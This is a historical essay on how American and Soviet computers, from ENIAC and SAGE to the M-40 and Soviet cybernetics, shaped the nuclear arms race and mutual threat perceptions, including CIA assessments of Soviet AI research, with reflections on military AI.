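# How American and Soviet computing fed the nuclear arms race, and what it implies for military AI

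## Computers in the nuclear rivalry

In the nuclear arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union built up nuclear weapons, and the means to deliver them and defend against them, from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The electronic digital computer is about as old as the arms race. ENIAC, the first one in America, began work at the University of Pennsylvania in late 1945, and its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing. Over the next four decades, both countries put computers into their strategic systems, meaning the weapons, sensors and command networks they intended for nuclear war with each other. It is harder to determine how far one side's computers pushed the other side to build more, a question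 that bears on the current claim that military AI will speed up technological competition.

### Why nuclear war needed fast machines

Some of the work was arithmetic whose results would still be useful a day late. The designers of the first atomic bombs had used desk calculators and punched cards, and ENIAC and its successors did the same sort of calculations much faster. The US Army had paid for ENIAC, which also produced ballistics tables for the Army's guns. Soviet weapons scientists calculated missile trajectories at two separate institutions so that each could check the other's results. They also used an early computer to work out how the way a fragmentation warhead burst affected the chance of destroying a target.

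Air defence needed real-time computers, which calculate fast enough to keep up with events. A jet bomber flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres every minute. To stop it, the defenders must take successive radar readings, work out its course and speed, predict where it will be when a fighter can reach it, and repeat the process when it turns. A few people at a plotting table can do this for a handful of aircraft, but a large raid seen by many radars at once requires a machine that can finish the calculations before the readings are out of date. The first general-purpose real-time computer, Whirlwind at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started as a flight simulator for the US Navy. Its designer, Jay Forrester, turned to digital electronics because he judged that analogue machines, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages, would be too slow.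 The Air Force later adopted Whirlwind for SAGE, its automated air-defence network.

Missiles left even less time for calculation. The warhead of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile that can reach another continent, travels at roughly seven kilometres a second. The missile's engines burn only for the first few minutes, and the warhead then coasts, so the guidance system has to remove most errors of speed and direction while the engines are still running. Sergei Lebedev, who built the first Soviet stored-program computer, told his government that electronic computers would be fast enough to steer a missile by continuously calculating and correcting its path. Anti-ballistic missile defence (ABM), the attempt to destroy incoming warheads, needed the same speed from computers on the ground. The Soviet M-40 computer, which controlled tracking radars and guided the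 interceptor, performed up to 40,000 operations a second. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum records that in March 1961 it was used in the first test in which an interceptor with a fragmentation warhead destroyed a ballistic missile's warhead. Computers were also needed for attack warning, where they had to distinguish a raid from noise in the radar echoes within minutes.

### Two computing establishments

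In the United States, the armed services funded computing through contracts with universities and companies. The National Research Council estimates that the government provided about three-quarters of the computer field's funding in the 1950s. Government spending on computers was $15 million to $20 million a year by 1950, much less than its spending on missiles. The Office of Naval Research helped pay for the computer that the mathematician John von Neumann built at Princeton, and government laboratories and companies copied its design. IBM's first commercial computer, the 701, was known as the "Defense Calculator". The Computer History Museum's *Military/Aerospace* describes it as mainly a response to the Korean War, and IBM went ahead partly because the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore had each promised to take at least one. Federal contracts paid for more than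 half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s and about 35 per cent in 1963.

No one planned this arrangement. Each agency bought what it needed, and critics complained of waste and duplication. But the knowledge spread beyond the military projects. MIT licensed Whirlwind's magnetic-core memory to many manufacturers. The Systems Development Corporation, which wrote the software for SAGE, had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963, and 6,000 of them had left for other businesses. Its policy was not to match outside salary offers. By the mid-1960s, the commercial industry could survive without military orders.

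Soviet computing developed to serve three crash programmes, for nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and radar. *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001) traces them to three special committees that Stalin's government created between 1945 and 1947. The radar committee also oversaw missile defence. The committees could take money, materials and people from any part of the economy. Finance Ministry officials complained about the nuclear committee, without effect. By the end of 1948, the directorate that ran the nuclear project employed 55,000 people, not counting construction workers.

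By comparison, the first Soviet digital computers seem almost like private projects. Lebedev finished his Small Electronic Calculating Machine, the MESM, in Kiev in December 1951 with 12 designers and 15 technicians. Nine people built the M-1 in Moscow, and one participant remembered it as practically the laboratory head's hobby. Serious support came with a secret decree of January 1950, which assigned two organisations to build large high-speed computers. The Academy of Sciences built the BESM and the Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction built the STRELA, and the ministry won the contest. In his Nautilus magazine article *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), Gerovitch counts seven copies of the STRELA, whose military work included hydrogen bomb design and simulations of nuclear strikes.

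Soviet military computing took priority over civilian science. In 1955 the Academy opened a nominally civilian computation centre, and a commission recommended that at least a fifth of the machine time go to unclassified problems. The commission's members were all defence researchers, who often divided the time among themselves and quarrelled over it. Some disputes reached the Chairman of the Council of Ministers. Georgii Grechko, a cosmonaut who worked there in the mid-1950s, recalled that bomb designers used the machine by day and rocket designers by night, leaving perhaps five minutes for theoretical astronomy. The Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computer Technology built the M-40 for missile defence in 1958 and a few months later finished a general-purpose machine that ran at half the speed.

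Secrecy isolated Soviet engineers from one another as well as from the Americans. In 1955 an engineer at the Academy's institute complained that he and his colleagues knew more about foreign research than about work at the ministry's rival bureau. Gerovitch warns against treating such distortions as purely Soviet, since military money and secrecy shaped American computing too. The most important difference for the later rivalry is that American computers spread quickly into business and Soviet ones mostly did not.

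### Deterrence, and why one side's defence can alarm the other

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making sure that the attacker would suffer intolerably for it. It depends on a country's ability to strike back after being attacked, not just on how many bombs it owns. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter wrote in 1958 for RAND, an Air Force-sponsored research corporation, pointed out that even a large arsenal might fail to deter if the enemy could destroy it first. The weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate are called a country's second-strike force.

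Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, said in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (McNamara, 1967) that the alert forces of the United States carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. By those figures, and assuming every surviving weapon reached its target, a Soviet attack would have to eliminate more than 1,800 weapons to prevent that damage. McNamara used the term "first-strike capability" only for the ability to wipe out the other side's second-strike force, not for the ability to fire first.

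Counterforce means aiming nuclear attacks at the enemy's nuclear weapons instead of his cities. McNamara (1962) recommended it in his *"No Cities" Speech*, and it sounds more humane, but a force that can destroy missiles in their silos looks to the other side like preparation for a first strike. Computers affect this threat in several ways. Better guidance makes counterforce feasible, and a missile defence that would fail against a full attack might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. Fast warning makes a first strike less effective, because it may let the victim fire before the warheads land, but this policy, called launch on warning, requires trusting the sensors.

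McNamara also said that planners must assume the worst plausible case about an opponent. If both sides do this, each one's precautions become part of the other's worst case. This is the underlying cause of action and reaction, in which one side's weapon programme causes the other to start or enlarge its own. McNamara's example in the same 1967 speech, as summarised in the University of Toronto's *18 September 1967*, was missile defence. If the United States built a heavy ABM system, the Soviet Union would add warheads until as many got through as before, and both countries would have spent a great deal to end up where they started.

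The speech contains its own complication. McNamara noted that the Soviet Union was already deploying an ABM system, and then announced that the United States would build a light one, directed at China. Anyone who went by the dates alone would count the American decision as a reaction to the Soviet one, when the stated reason was a third country. (The stated reason may not have been the whole reason either.)

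Not everyone accepts this pattern. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) objects that critics of American weapons programmes have repeated it since the early 1960s with little knowledge of how the two sides interacted. Time's *The ABM* treats action and reaction as the controlling factor in the race, but it also reports that the United States concluded in 1965 that the Russians had given up competing in numbers, and that they later surged ahead. That surge might have been a late response to the American build-up of the early 1960s, or it might have had little to do with it. The National Security Archive (2021), introducing documents from the period when McNamara lectured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on the dangers of missile defence, concludes that neither side would accept inferiority and that both sought advantage. A government that wants advantage can enlarge its arsenal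 without prompting from its rival.

### Automation and artificial intelligence

In these systems, automation means that a machine takes over a task by following rules people have worked out beforehand, such as how to steer an interceptor given certain radar readings. Artificial intelligence was the more ambitious attempt to make machines reason, solve problems or learn, where learning means that the machine changes its own rules in response to examples. The two developed together, often on the same budgets. In 1958, with government support, a team under John McCarthy at MIT began to implement LISP, which became the usual programming language for AI. In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), created after the alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik, opened an office for computing research, partly because President Kennedy had called for better command and control of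 the armed forces. ARPA's director assigned the office the fundamental problems of computing, with improvements in command systems to follow eventually. The office's first head, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, wanted machines that would help people think.

In the Soviet Union much of this work was called cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had launched in 1948. The Soviet press of the early 1950s denounced cybernetics as a pseudo-science. Computer designers did not defend it and kept building machines, taking care to write "storage" where Americans wrote "memory". But by 1961 the Communist Party's programme named cybernetics as one of the sciences that would help to build communism.

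Suspicion of thinking machines outlived the campaign, and many who shared it were enthusiastic about computing. *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (Kirtchik, 2023) retells a 1961 story by the engineer and writer Anatoly Dneprov, in which 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium pass ones and zeros to each other according to instructions. Hours later, they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese, a language none of them understood. Soviet specialists concluded that a computer is a tool for thinking with. Their AI programme of the 1970s and 1980s therefore dealt with controlling large, complicated organisations, under the name "situational management". Germogen Pospelov, who did most to establish the field in Soviet institutions, told the Academy in 1986 that artificial intelligence in the literal sense did not exist and never would, while asking it to set up a council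 on the subject. The Academy did so in 1987.

The machines that guided missiles, tracked bombers and raised alarms for most of the Cold War were automated in the first sense. These were the systems that the other side could fear, copy or try to defeat, and they supply most of the evidence of how computing fed the arms race. AI entered the rivalry late, mainly as research and announced plans. Any argument from this history to present-day AI therefore has to account for the fact that nobody writes out the rules of a system that learns, whereas the designers of a 1960s interceptor computer wrote out every rule it followed, even if they did not foresee every consequence.

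### Testing a claim of cause and effect

To show that one side's computing influenced the other's, a historian has to establish what the first side built or announced and when, what documents show about the other side's response, and what else could explain that response. A decree or memorandum that names the rival's system is much stronger evidence than the appearance of a similar machine five years later. Other explanations are the easiest part to overlook. For example, Soviet secrecy about computers was partly a precaution against American spies, but Gerovitch found that the ministry behind the STRELA also used the secrecy rules to stop the Academy from publicising its competing machine.

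The Soviet record is much thinner than the American one. Russian archives are only partly open, and military files are among the hardest to see. The main collections Gerovitch lists are those of the Academy of Sciences and former Communist Party archives, not the Defence Ministry, and he noted in 2001 that no systematic study of Soviet military computing existed. The catalogue entry for *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010) calls it the only first-person account of how modern computing began in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. The absence of a Soviet document about an American system is therefore weak evidence that no one in Moscow reacted to it. A similar gap in American records would be stronger evidence, because many more of them are public.

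The main dates, military and technical together, run as follows.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 1950 | A secret Soviet decree starts two large computer projects; the Korean War begins |
| 1951 | Lebedev's group completes the MESM in Kiev |
| 1953 | The Soviet Union tests a thermonuclear device |
| 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik |
| 1958 | The first SAGE centre opens; the United States founds ARPA; Soviet engineers complete the M-40 |
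| 1961 | A Soviet interceptor destroys a ballistic missile warhead in a test |
| 1962 | ARPA opens its computing office |
| 1967 | McNamara describes action and reaction and announces a light American ABM system |
| 1970 | The United States deploys its first missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRV), warheads that can each strike a different target |
| 1972 | The two countries sign the ABM Treaty, which limits missile defences |
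| 1983 | President Reagan announces the research programme that becomes the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against missiles |
| 1987 | The Soviet Academy of Sciences sets up its council on AI |
| 1991 | The two countries sign the START treaty on cutting strategic weapons; the Soviet Union dissolves |

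## Fear of falling behind: how each side judged the other's computers

In September 1950 Mikhail Lavrentyev, a mathematician who specialised in modelling explosions, told the staff of the Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow that Soviet computing was 10 to 15 years behind American computing. He showed them photographs of a new high-speed computer the Americans had built for military use, and gave them five years to catch up. Gerovitch found a record of the speech in a Moscow archive. The speech is an early example of a perceived gap, meaning a belief, true or false, that a rival is ahead in some weapon or technology.

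The Soviet lag was real, but the number makes little sense if taken literally. In 1950 nobody was ten years ahead in electronic computers, because ENIAC had started work less than five years earlier. Lavrentyev may have been guessing how long the Soviet electronics industry would need to catch up, or he may simply have wanted a frightening figure.

### How a lag became a programme

A secret decree had launched the Soviet computer projects in January 1950, before the speech. Lavrentyev was passing on pressure that he had helped to create. In October 1947 he told a general meeting of the Academy of Sciences that Soviet mathematicians had caught up with the West in the basic branches of their subject but risked falling behind in "machine mathematics", and he proposed a special institute for it. The Academy founded one in September 1948. He also reportedly wrote to Stalin about the importance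 of digital computers for defence. After the decree, the Academy made him director of the institute and gave it 100 new posts and a hastily built new building. His patron Nikita Khrushchev, who had just taken charge of the Moscow Party organisation, promised his personal support. The whole institute had 60 people in 1948, and by April 1952 Sergei Lebedev's laboratory alone had almost 150.

Much of what these people knew about American machines came from print. A Soviet mathematics journal devoted a double issue to computing machinery in 1946, and in 1949 it published a complete outline of the stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory along with its data. It drew the outline from open Western publications. Spies may have supplied more. A former intelligence officer at the Soviet consulate in New York said that between 1942 and 1946 he collected over 20,000 pages of classified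 documents from seven agents in American companies with military contracts, and that some of the documents dealt with computers. It is not clear whether those pages reached the people who built the Soviet machines.

In 1952 Lebedev and Mstislav Keldysh, who ran the mathematics for the nuclear and missile programmes, wrote in a secret report that the Soviet Union had three large digital computers under construction, while the United States had 11 in operation and 10 more on the way. They asked for urgent measures. The following year Aksel Berg, the new Deputy Minister of Defence for radar, asked his subordinate Anatolii Kitov for a report on Western computing. The ministry then quickly organised three military computation centres, including one for the navy and one for the air force, and equipped them with STRELA computers.

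The Kitov episode is the clearest Soviet case in which a report about the rival's machines led to a programme. But the ministry might have wanted the centres anyway, because weapons designers were short of computer time regardless of what the Americans had. Petitions for money often mentioned America. Gerovitch notes that Soviet leaders distrusted their own scientists and tended to support an innovation only after the West had recognised it. A scientist who wanted a computer therefore had good reason to point out that the Americans had one.

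### A pseudo-science with useful machines

The Soviet press campaign against American cybernetics made borrowing from America awkward in these years. Gerovitch describes two conflicting slogans, under which scientists were to both "overtake and surpass" Western science and "criticize and destroy" it. In December 1952, a leader of the Party organisation at Lavrentyev's institute told his colleagues that one of their most important tasks was to weed idealism and metaphysics out of science.

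The two campaigns could coexist because the critics called cybernetics false and dangerous, sometimes in the same article, but described the computer as a real achievement. They objected to comparing it with a brain, and computer designers went along with them. Lebedev and Keldysh called the comparison totally absurd in the same secret report that asked for more machines. Translators also kept the technology and rejected the ideas. The Russian edition of an American computer book usually appeared within two years of the original, with a preface that denounced its ideology. The Russian editor of *High-Speed Computing Devices* announced in 1952 that he had removed its dubious analogies between people and machines. Wiener's *Cybernetics*, which consisted largely of such analogies, was not published in Russian until ten years after the original.

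Soviet specialists presented computers as giant calculators and played down their use in economics and biology. There is little sign that this narrow view held up military computing, which needed calculators. But when cybernetics came back into favour, its supporters announced ambitions they had held back for ten years, and Americans paid attention.

### What Americans could read

At first, little information about Soviet computers was public. In August 1951 Lavrentyev complained to the Party's Central Committee that a newspaper article on them would lead any qualified foreign reader to conclude that the country was about ten years behind the United States. He had told his own staff roughly the same thing eleven months earlier. The rival ministry complained that the article gave away too much, and its view prevailed. In December 1954 the institute's deputy director, Dmitrii Panov, argued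 in a classified report that pretending to have no electronic computers was like pretending to have no railways. The Soviet Union announced its machines in October 1955, at a conference in Darmstadt, West Germany.

Two months later the *New York Times* reported on its front page that Americans had found a Soviet "electronic brain" equal to the best in the United States. *What Did the Americans Know?*, a survey of American press coverage of Soviet computing, identifies the machine as the Academy's BESM. The survey also describes a 1959 tour of the Soviet Union by a delegation of American computer specialists. One of them, Willis Ware of RAND, gave the *Times* an account of the visit, and the paper printed it under a headline about Soviet gains in computer design. RAND hired a Russian translator in 1962 and built up a group that studied Soviet computing only from open publications. Its staff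 came to realise that the Soviets had planted some false claims in those publications.

The 1955 headline had some basis, since an improved BESM became the fastest computer in Europe, according to Nautilus. But the American alarm of the 1960s was about how many computers the Soviets had and how they used them, and one good machine in one institute is little evidence of either.

### The cybernetics alarm

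In October 1961 the Academy's cybernetics council published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, in time for the congress that added cybernetics to the Party's programme. In it Kitov, who had reported on Western computing, proposed linking computer centres across the country into a single automated system for running the economy. An American reviewer recalled Khrushchev's threat to "bury" the West and suggested that he might have been counting partly on cybernetics to do it. The CIA set up a branch to study the subject. *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), an essay in Baltic Worlds that Gerovitch based partly on American archives, describes what followed.

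John J. Ford, who headed the CIA's task force on Soviet cybernetics, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials on 15 October 1962 at the home of Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara. Ford argued that the Soviet commitment to a cybernetic strategy seriously threatened Western society. The talk went well until news arrived that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba.

On 17 October 1962 Ford, who worked at the CIA, sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a special assistant to President Kennedy. He wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on Soviet cybernetics. According to Ford, the communist countries had a joint programme to win the East-West contest through cybernetics, while the United States had neither a programme nor a philosophy. On 20 October, during the Cuban missile crisis, Schlesinger warned Robert Kennedy that by 1970 the Soviet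 Union might run whole complexes of industries with self-teaching computers that used feedback to correct their own operation. If Americans went on neglecting cybernetics, he wrote, "we are finished".

Each person in this chain was more alarmed than the evidence justified. Soviet cyberneticians wrote enthusiastically about what computers could do for a planned economy, and CIA analysts mistook their enthusiasm for government policy. Schlesinger then predicted when that policy would take effect. Meanwhile, Soviet officials, whose authority depended on making economic decisions by hand, were stalling the reform with reviews and reorganisations.

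Schlesinger took the matter to the President in November, once the crisis had eased, and Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the two countries' efforts. Wiesner was a good choice for a calm assessment, since he had run MIT's electrical engineering department and regarded Norbert Wiener as his mentor. He assembled a panel chaired by the biophysicist Walter Rosenblith. Its members included the mathematician John Tukey, the psychologist George Miller, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, and Ware, who had seen Soviet computers in person.

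Arrow had already concluded before the panel existed that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the operations research (mathematical analysis of how to run things efficiently) that American corporations were doing. He wrote this on 1 November 1962 to Walter Heller, the President's chief economic adviser, adding that the Soviets were collecting a great deal of economic data but nobody had worked out how to use it. In February 1963 Wiesner received a manuscript from the Hungarian émigré writer George Paloczi-Horvath, who predicted that a "computer-gap" and a "programmer-gap" would soon replace the missile gap, the recent American belief, soon disproved, that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Wiesner thought the idea of a cybernetics gap "ridiculous in the extreme", but he paid for Paloczi-Horvath's further research.

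The panel met several times in 1963 and lapsed after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation. Its members had already found little to fear by then, so those events explain when it ended but not why it led to no programme. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who took part in the work, recalled in his 1991 memoir that they had called the CIA's report on Soviet cybernetics a fairy story. He added that if they had reached a more alarming verdict, American AI research could have had all the money it wanted for years. Simon was writing humorously and almost three decades later, but Arrow's letter shows that at least one member held that view at the time.

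In 1964 Wiesner went to the Soviet Union to look for himself. The only modern automated factory he could find bottled champagne.

### The CIA's study of Soviet artificial intelligence

The CIA continued its own work, sending a secret report on Soviet cybernetics to about a hundred people across the government in February 1964. In July it followed with a study of AI alone, *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR* (CIA, 1964), which relied chiefly on open Soviet publications available by 1 May. Its analysts concluded that Soviet research was about as advanced as American work and would probably continue to advance at least as fast as research in the West. They thought significant theoretical achievements within five years were highly probable, and expected that Soviet engineers could then build the equipment.

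They covered five fields: search (trying out possible solutions to a problem), pattern recognition, machine learning, planning and induction, and models of the brain. They left out ordinary computing and the control of industrial processes. They judged that Soviet work in the first three fields compared favourably with American work, and that planning and induction were at an early stage in both countries.

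Some of the research was good by the standards of the day. Mark Ayzerman's programs at the Institute of Automation and Telemechanics in Moscow learned to read handwritten digits. They represented each digit as a point in a space with one dimension for each measurement of the digit. The method relied on an assumption by Ayzerman's colleague E. M. Braverman that different people's versions of the same digit lie close together in that space. One program gave each example an influence that weakened with distance, and assigned a new digit to the class with the strongest influence at its point. After ten examples of each of five digits, it made no mistakes on 150 new samples of each. With all ten digits, it got 85 per cent right. The CIA's analysts noted that an American device for identifying sonar contacts, then close to entering service, worked in a very similar way.

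Their finding of parity had weaker support than results like these. They admitted that the field had no agreed criteria for judging progress, so an American who found no Soviet work on the approach he favoured would rate the Russians lower, while opponents of that approach would credit them with avoiding a dead end. They knew some Soviet papers only by title. They inferred the faster Soviet rate of progress mainly from official enthusiasm, including the freedom with which Soviet scientists debated whether machines could think. (About 1,000 specialists had attended a Moscow conference on the philosophy of cybernetics in June 1962.) That freedom suggests the authorities approved of the subject, but it is weak evidence of how fast research was moving. Treating enthusiasm as a sign of commitment had already misled Ford.

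The estimate of rough parity may not have been far wrong for Soviet theory. An American specialist who reviewed Soviet work on the logical design of switching circuits judged the Soviet Union to be behind the United States overall but ahead on several particular problems, and the CIA cited the review two years later. Mathematicians can produce results of that kind with few machines. The forecast that engineers would turn the theories into equipment was more doubtful, because that depended on an electronics industry.

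### Counting the machines

The CIA had a reasonable idea of how many computers the Soviet Union owned well before Ford's briefing. *Digital Computers in the Soviet Union* (Czapla, 1962), a survey the CIA filed in May 1962, put the total at around 600 in mid-1960. Czapla reached this figure mainly by multiplying production rates by time. Soviet factories had made about five of the small URAL computers a month since 1955 and five of the M-3 model since 1957. By this estimate, more than half of the 600 were URALs, which originally performed only 100 operations a second. That August, the American trade magazine *Datamation* printed a survey of Soviet computers by an author with almost the same name, V. P. Capla.

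For later years the fullest count comes from the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), which estimated that Soviet factories built 70 computers in 1956, 290 in 1959 and 310 in 1962, with a total of about 1,500 from 1956 through 1962. From 1955 to 1969 they built about 5,200, against roughly 90,000 in the United States. The analysts called the industry "troubled and lagging", with much of the assembly done by hand, unreliable printers and tape drives, and factories that gave customers hardly any help after delivery. Some customers waited months for anyone who could program the machine. The plans for running the economy by computer needed machines that could handle large quantities of records, but most Soviet models were much better suited to scientific calculation.

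These totals are rough. For each model, the analysts used either production reports or known installations, whichever gave the higher count, and interpolated to fill the gaps. But only an enormous error could account for a difference of 17 to 1. If anything, the earlier figure was too low, since the CIA's later estimates imply that the Soviets had built nearly 800 machines by mid-1960.

American intelligence in the 1960s exaggerated how far Soviet computers formed a system, though it did not greatly exaggerate their number. The Baltic Worlds essay compares several CIA claims with what existed. In 1964 the agency reported that architects were drawing up plans for the Moscow centre of an automated economic information system, on a site already chosen. The institute responsible for developing the idea had no building of its own and no computer. It received its first computer, a slow and unreliable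 machine, in 1967 and put it in a local high school. Its first network consisted of two machines. A CIA report of 1966 identified 350 computer centres that might become nodes of a national network, but few Soviet centres had more than one machine and none was connected to a network. Lithuania had nine computers in 1968.

The CIA's own reporting contained some of the corrections. *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966), from the agency's Office of Scientific Intelligence, described accelerating progress, six new cybernetics institutes and more than 100 computer centres that the office had not seen before. It also reported that the Soviets were still at an early stage with the network and would need years to make the new BESM-6 computer widely available.

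None of this settles how good Soviet military computers were. The CIA admitted in *Foreign Computer Capabilities* (1969) that it had no positive information on the digital computers in any Soviet military system. It inferred from Soviet successes with warheads, missiles and spacecraft that the computers must have been adequate. The list of models behind the 1971 count omits the M-40, which ran the Soviet missile-defence test. The Soviet Defence Ministry was also building its own network. When the economists asked to share it, they were refused, on the grounds that the military got all the money it asked for, the economists got none, and cooperation would leave both with nothing. Americans who worried about Soviet computing in the 1960s were mostly looking at the civilian side, which the Soviet government had decided not to fund.

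### What the alarm paid for

The alarm led to little direct American spending. It supported the CIA's own analysts, a short-lived panel and the research of one Hungarian émigré, but did not produce the national cybernetics programme that Ford had wanted. RAND's translation project grew out of the exchange visits of 1959 rather than from this alarm.

A more ambitious claim is that the scare helped launch American AI and the research that led to the internet. Gerovitch makes a version of it in Baltic Worlds, arguing that the scare drew the attention of American science administrators to the interaction of people and machines. The timing and the personal connections fit this claim. In 1963, while Wiesner's panel was meeting, ARPA's computing office began to fund Project MAC at MIT and other AI work lavishly. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the office, had attended Wiener's weekly discussions at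 MIT, had worked closely with Rosenblith and Miller, and divided his time between ARPA and Wiesner's staff.

But the essay cites no budget paper in which anyone at ARPA used Soviet cybernetics to justify the money, and there is a simpler explanation. ARPA had opened the office, with military command and control in mind, before Kennedy asked Wiesner for a panel. Licklider had published his plan for partnerships between people and computers in 1960, and he sold it to the Pentagon by arguing that command and control was fundamentally a problem of how people and computers work together. That argument did not depend on Soviet cybernetics. Wiesner's panel had the best opportunity to use the alarm to win funding, but declined to do so. At most, the alarm may have made a few officials friendlier to a programme that already existed.

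The scare over Soviet cybernetics may have hurt cybernetics in the United States. Heinz von Foerster, a leading American cybernetician, remembered officials wanting to be rid of the field as fast as they could. Gerovitch thinks the scare linked the word "cybernetics" to communism and so made federal money harder to get. American researchers kept using many of Wiener's ideas but stopped calling them cybernetics.

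The American alarm may have produced so little partly because no agency was responsible for meeting the threat Ford had described. Soviet factories run by computers were not a weapon, and no armed service had a counter-weapon to propose. In Moscow, by contrast, Lavrentyev and Berg had sought computers for warheads, missiles and radar from a government that had already decided to pay for all three. By the late 1960s the American press was instead writing about Soviet efforts to catch up, which by then included a decision to model new Soviet computers on IBM's.

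## Automated air defence: SAGE and its Soviet counterparts

Unlike the cybernetics alarm, the fear of Soviet bombers led the United States to build the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), the largest programming effort of the 1950s. On 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft landed in Alaska with radioactive dust it had collected east of Kamchatka, and twenty days later President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. George Valley, an MIT physicist who advised the Air Force, visited one of its radar stations and found equipment left over from the Second World War and crews with very little training. By January 1950 he was chairing a committee that met weekly to work out how to stop bombers.

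MIT founded Lincoln Laboratory at the Air Force's request to carry out the plan, and the laboratory has published an account of the committee's reasoning. Radar cannot detect aircraft below the horizon, so a low-flying bomber could slip between widely spaced stations. It would need to fly low for only about a tenth of its journey, so it would lose little range. Closely spaced radars would close the gaps, but a central computer would have to combine all their readings in real time. Valley telephoned computer makers, who dismissed him as a crackpot. He then learned that Jay Forrester's group was building Whirlwind on his own campus, and that the Navy was about to stop paying for it.

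The Soviet test is a well-documented cause of SAGE, because a campaign for better radar defences had failed in 1948, before the test. The historian Paul Edwards describes this in the Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), the transcript of a lecture he gave with two men who had worked on SAGE. The Air Force got only a makeshift network of about 85 stations from that campaign, but funding increased sharply after the test.

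The bomb does not explain why the new air defence was built around a computer, though. Forrester's group needed a new sponsor and had already drawn up a 15-year, $2 billion plan for military computing. Many senior Air Force officers resisted SAGE because they expected to destroy Soviet bombers on the ground. Les Earnest, who helped design SAGE's interceptor guidance, thought the Air Force also wanted to outdo the Army's Nike anti-aircraft missiles.

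### From radar echo to interceptor

Equipment at SAGE's radar stations turned radar echoes into digital code and sent it over telephone lines. Valley's committee had tested this step in September 1950, when an aircraft flew past a radar at Hanscom Field in Massachusetts and its position appeared on Whirlwind's screen.

In the finished system the line ran to a direction centre, a windowless four-storey concrete building that housed two AN/FSQ-7 computers built by IBM. The two shared data, so one could take over if the other failed. The computer worked in 15-second cycles to match the sweep of the radar, and ran a different group of programs in each third of the cycle. Its programs joined successive radar readings into tracks, one for each aircraft. Its arithmetic unit could process both map coordinates of a position at once. Earnest thought this worked well for geography but made little sense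 for most of the machine's work.

The tracks appeared on the operators' screens. One group of operators watched all the traffic in the sector and passed any track they could not account for to an identification section, which decided whether it was hostile. A senior director then gave each hostile track to a weapons director, who chose whether to send fighters and assigned the interception to an intercept director. The computer calculated where the fighters could meet the bomber. At first the centre gave the pilot his heading, speed and altitude by voice radio; later a data link sent them to a cockpit display. The early guidance program did not allow for the room a fighter needs to turn, and programmers had to correct it. Near the target the fighter's own radar locked on, the pilot fired, and the computer guided him home.

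SAGE therefore calculated the geometry of an interception but could not launch a weapon on its own. A weapons director had to designate the target and an intercept director had to act on it. But the automatic parts could still malfunction. Earnest led the team that certified the Bomarc, a pilotless interceptor, to carry a nuclear warhead. The team found that if both telephone lines to a launch site failed, a box at the site amplified the noise on the line and treated it as a stream of commands. One engineer calculated that a firing command would appear by chance in a little over two minutes. A launch also needed a direction, a speed and an altitude within a set time, which noise was very unlikely to supply, so the missile would rise to its firing position and then abort. According to Earnest, this happened to a missile near Washington two weeks after he published the analysis. He was telling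 the story for laughs forty years later, but he also said that he headed the committee that fixed the fault.

### Centres, dates and cost

Sources disagree about the size of SAGE, mostly because they count different things. The Federation of American Scientists' *Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE)* gives 22 centres, and Edwards thought there were 23 sectors. James Wong, who led a team of SAGE programmers, counted 25 centres: 20 direction centres, four combat centres (the headquarters above them) and one combined centre at North Bay in Canada. Edwards also said that IBM built 56 computers. Two for each of Wong's centres makes 50, and Lincoln Laboratory, IBM's plant at Kingston and the programmers' base in Santa Monica also had machines for development. So 25 is probably right for the installations, and the lower figures may count places or sectors.

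The dates can be reconciled in the same way. Air Defense Command, which operated SAGE, dates the first sector, New York, to June 1958 in its history *Command and Control Planning 1958-1965*. FAS's date of January 1959 is for the first division, a group of sectors. John Lepingwell's *Soviet Assessments of North American Air Defense* (1986), an MIT study of Soviet officers' writing on the subject, dates the working system to December 1961. The Computer Museum History Center says the last centre was finished in 1963, perhaps because it includes North Bay. FAS says new control centres replaced SAGE in 1979, while Lepingwell and Edwards say it ended in 1983. The replacement may have begun in 1979 and finished in 1983.

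SAGE cost $8 billion in 1964 dollars according to the museum, and $4 billion to $12 billion in dollars of about 1960 according to Edwards. IBM received about $500 million for the computers, at most about an eighth of the total.

### Why the missile made it obsolete

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, eight months before the first SAGE sector began operating. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could soon carry a warhead to America, and Air Defense Command recognised that SAGE could not detect such a missile.

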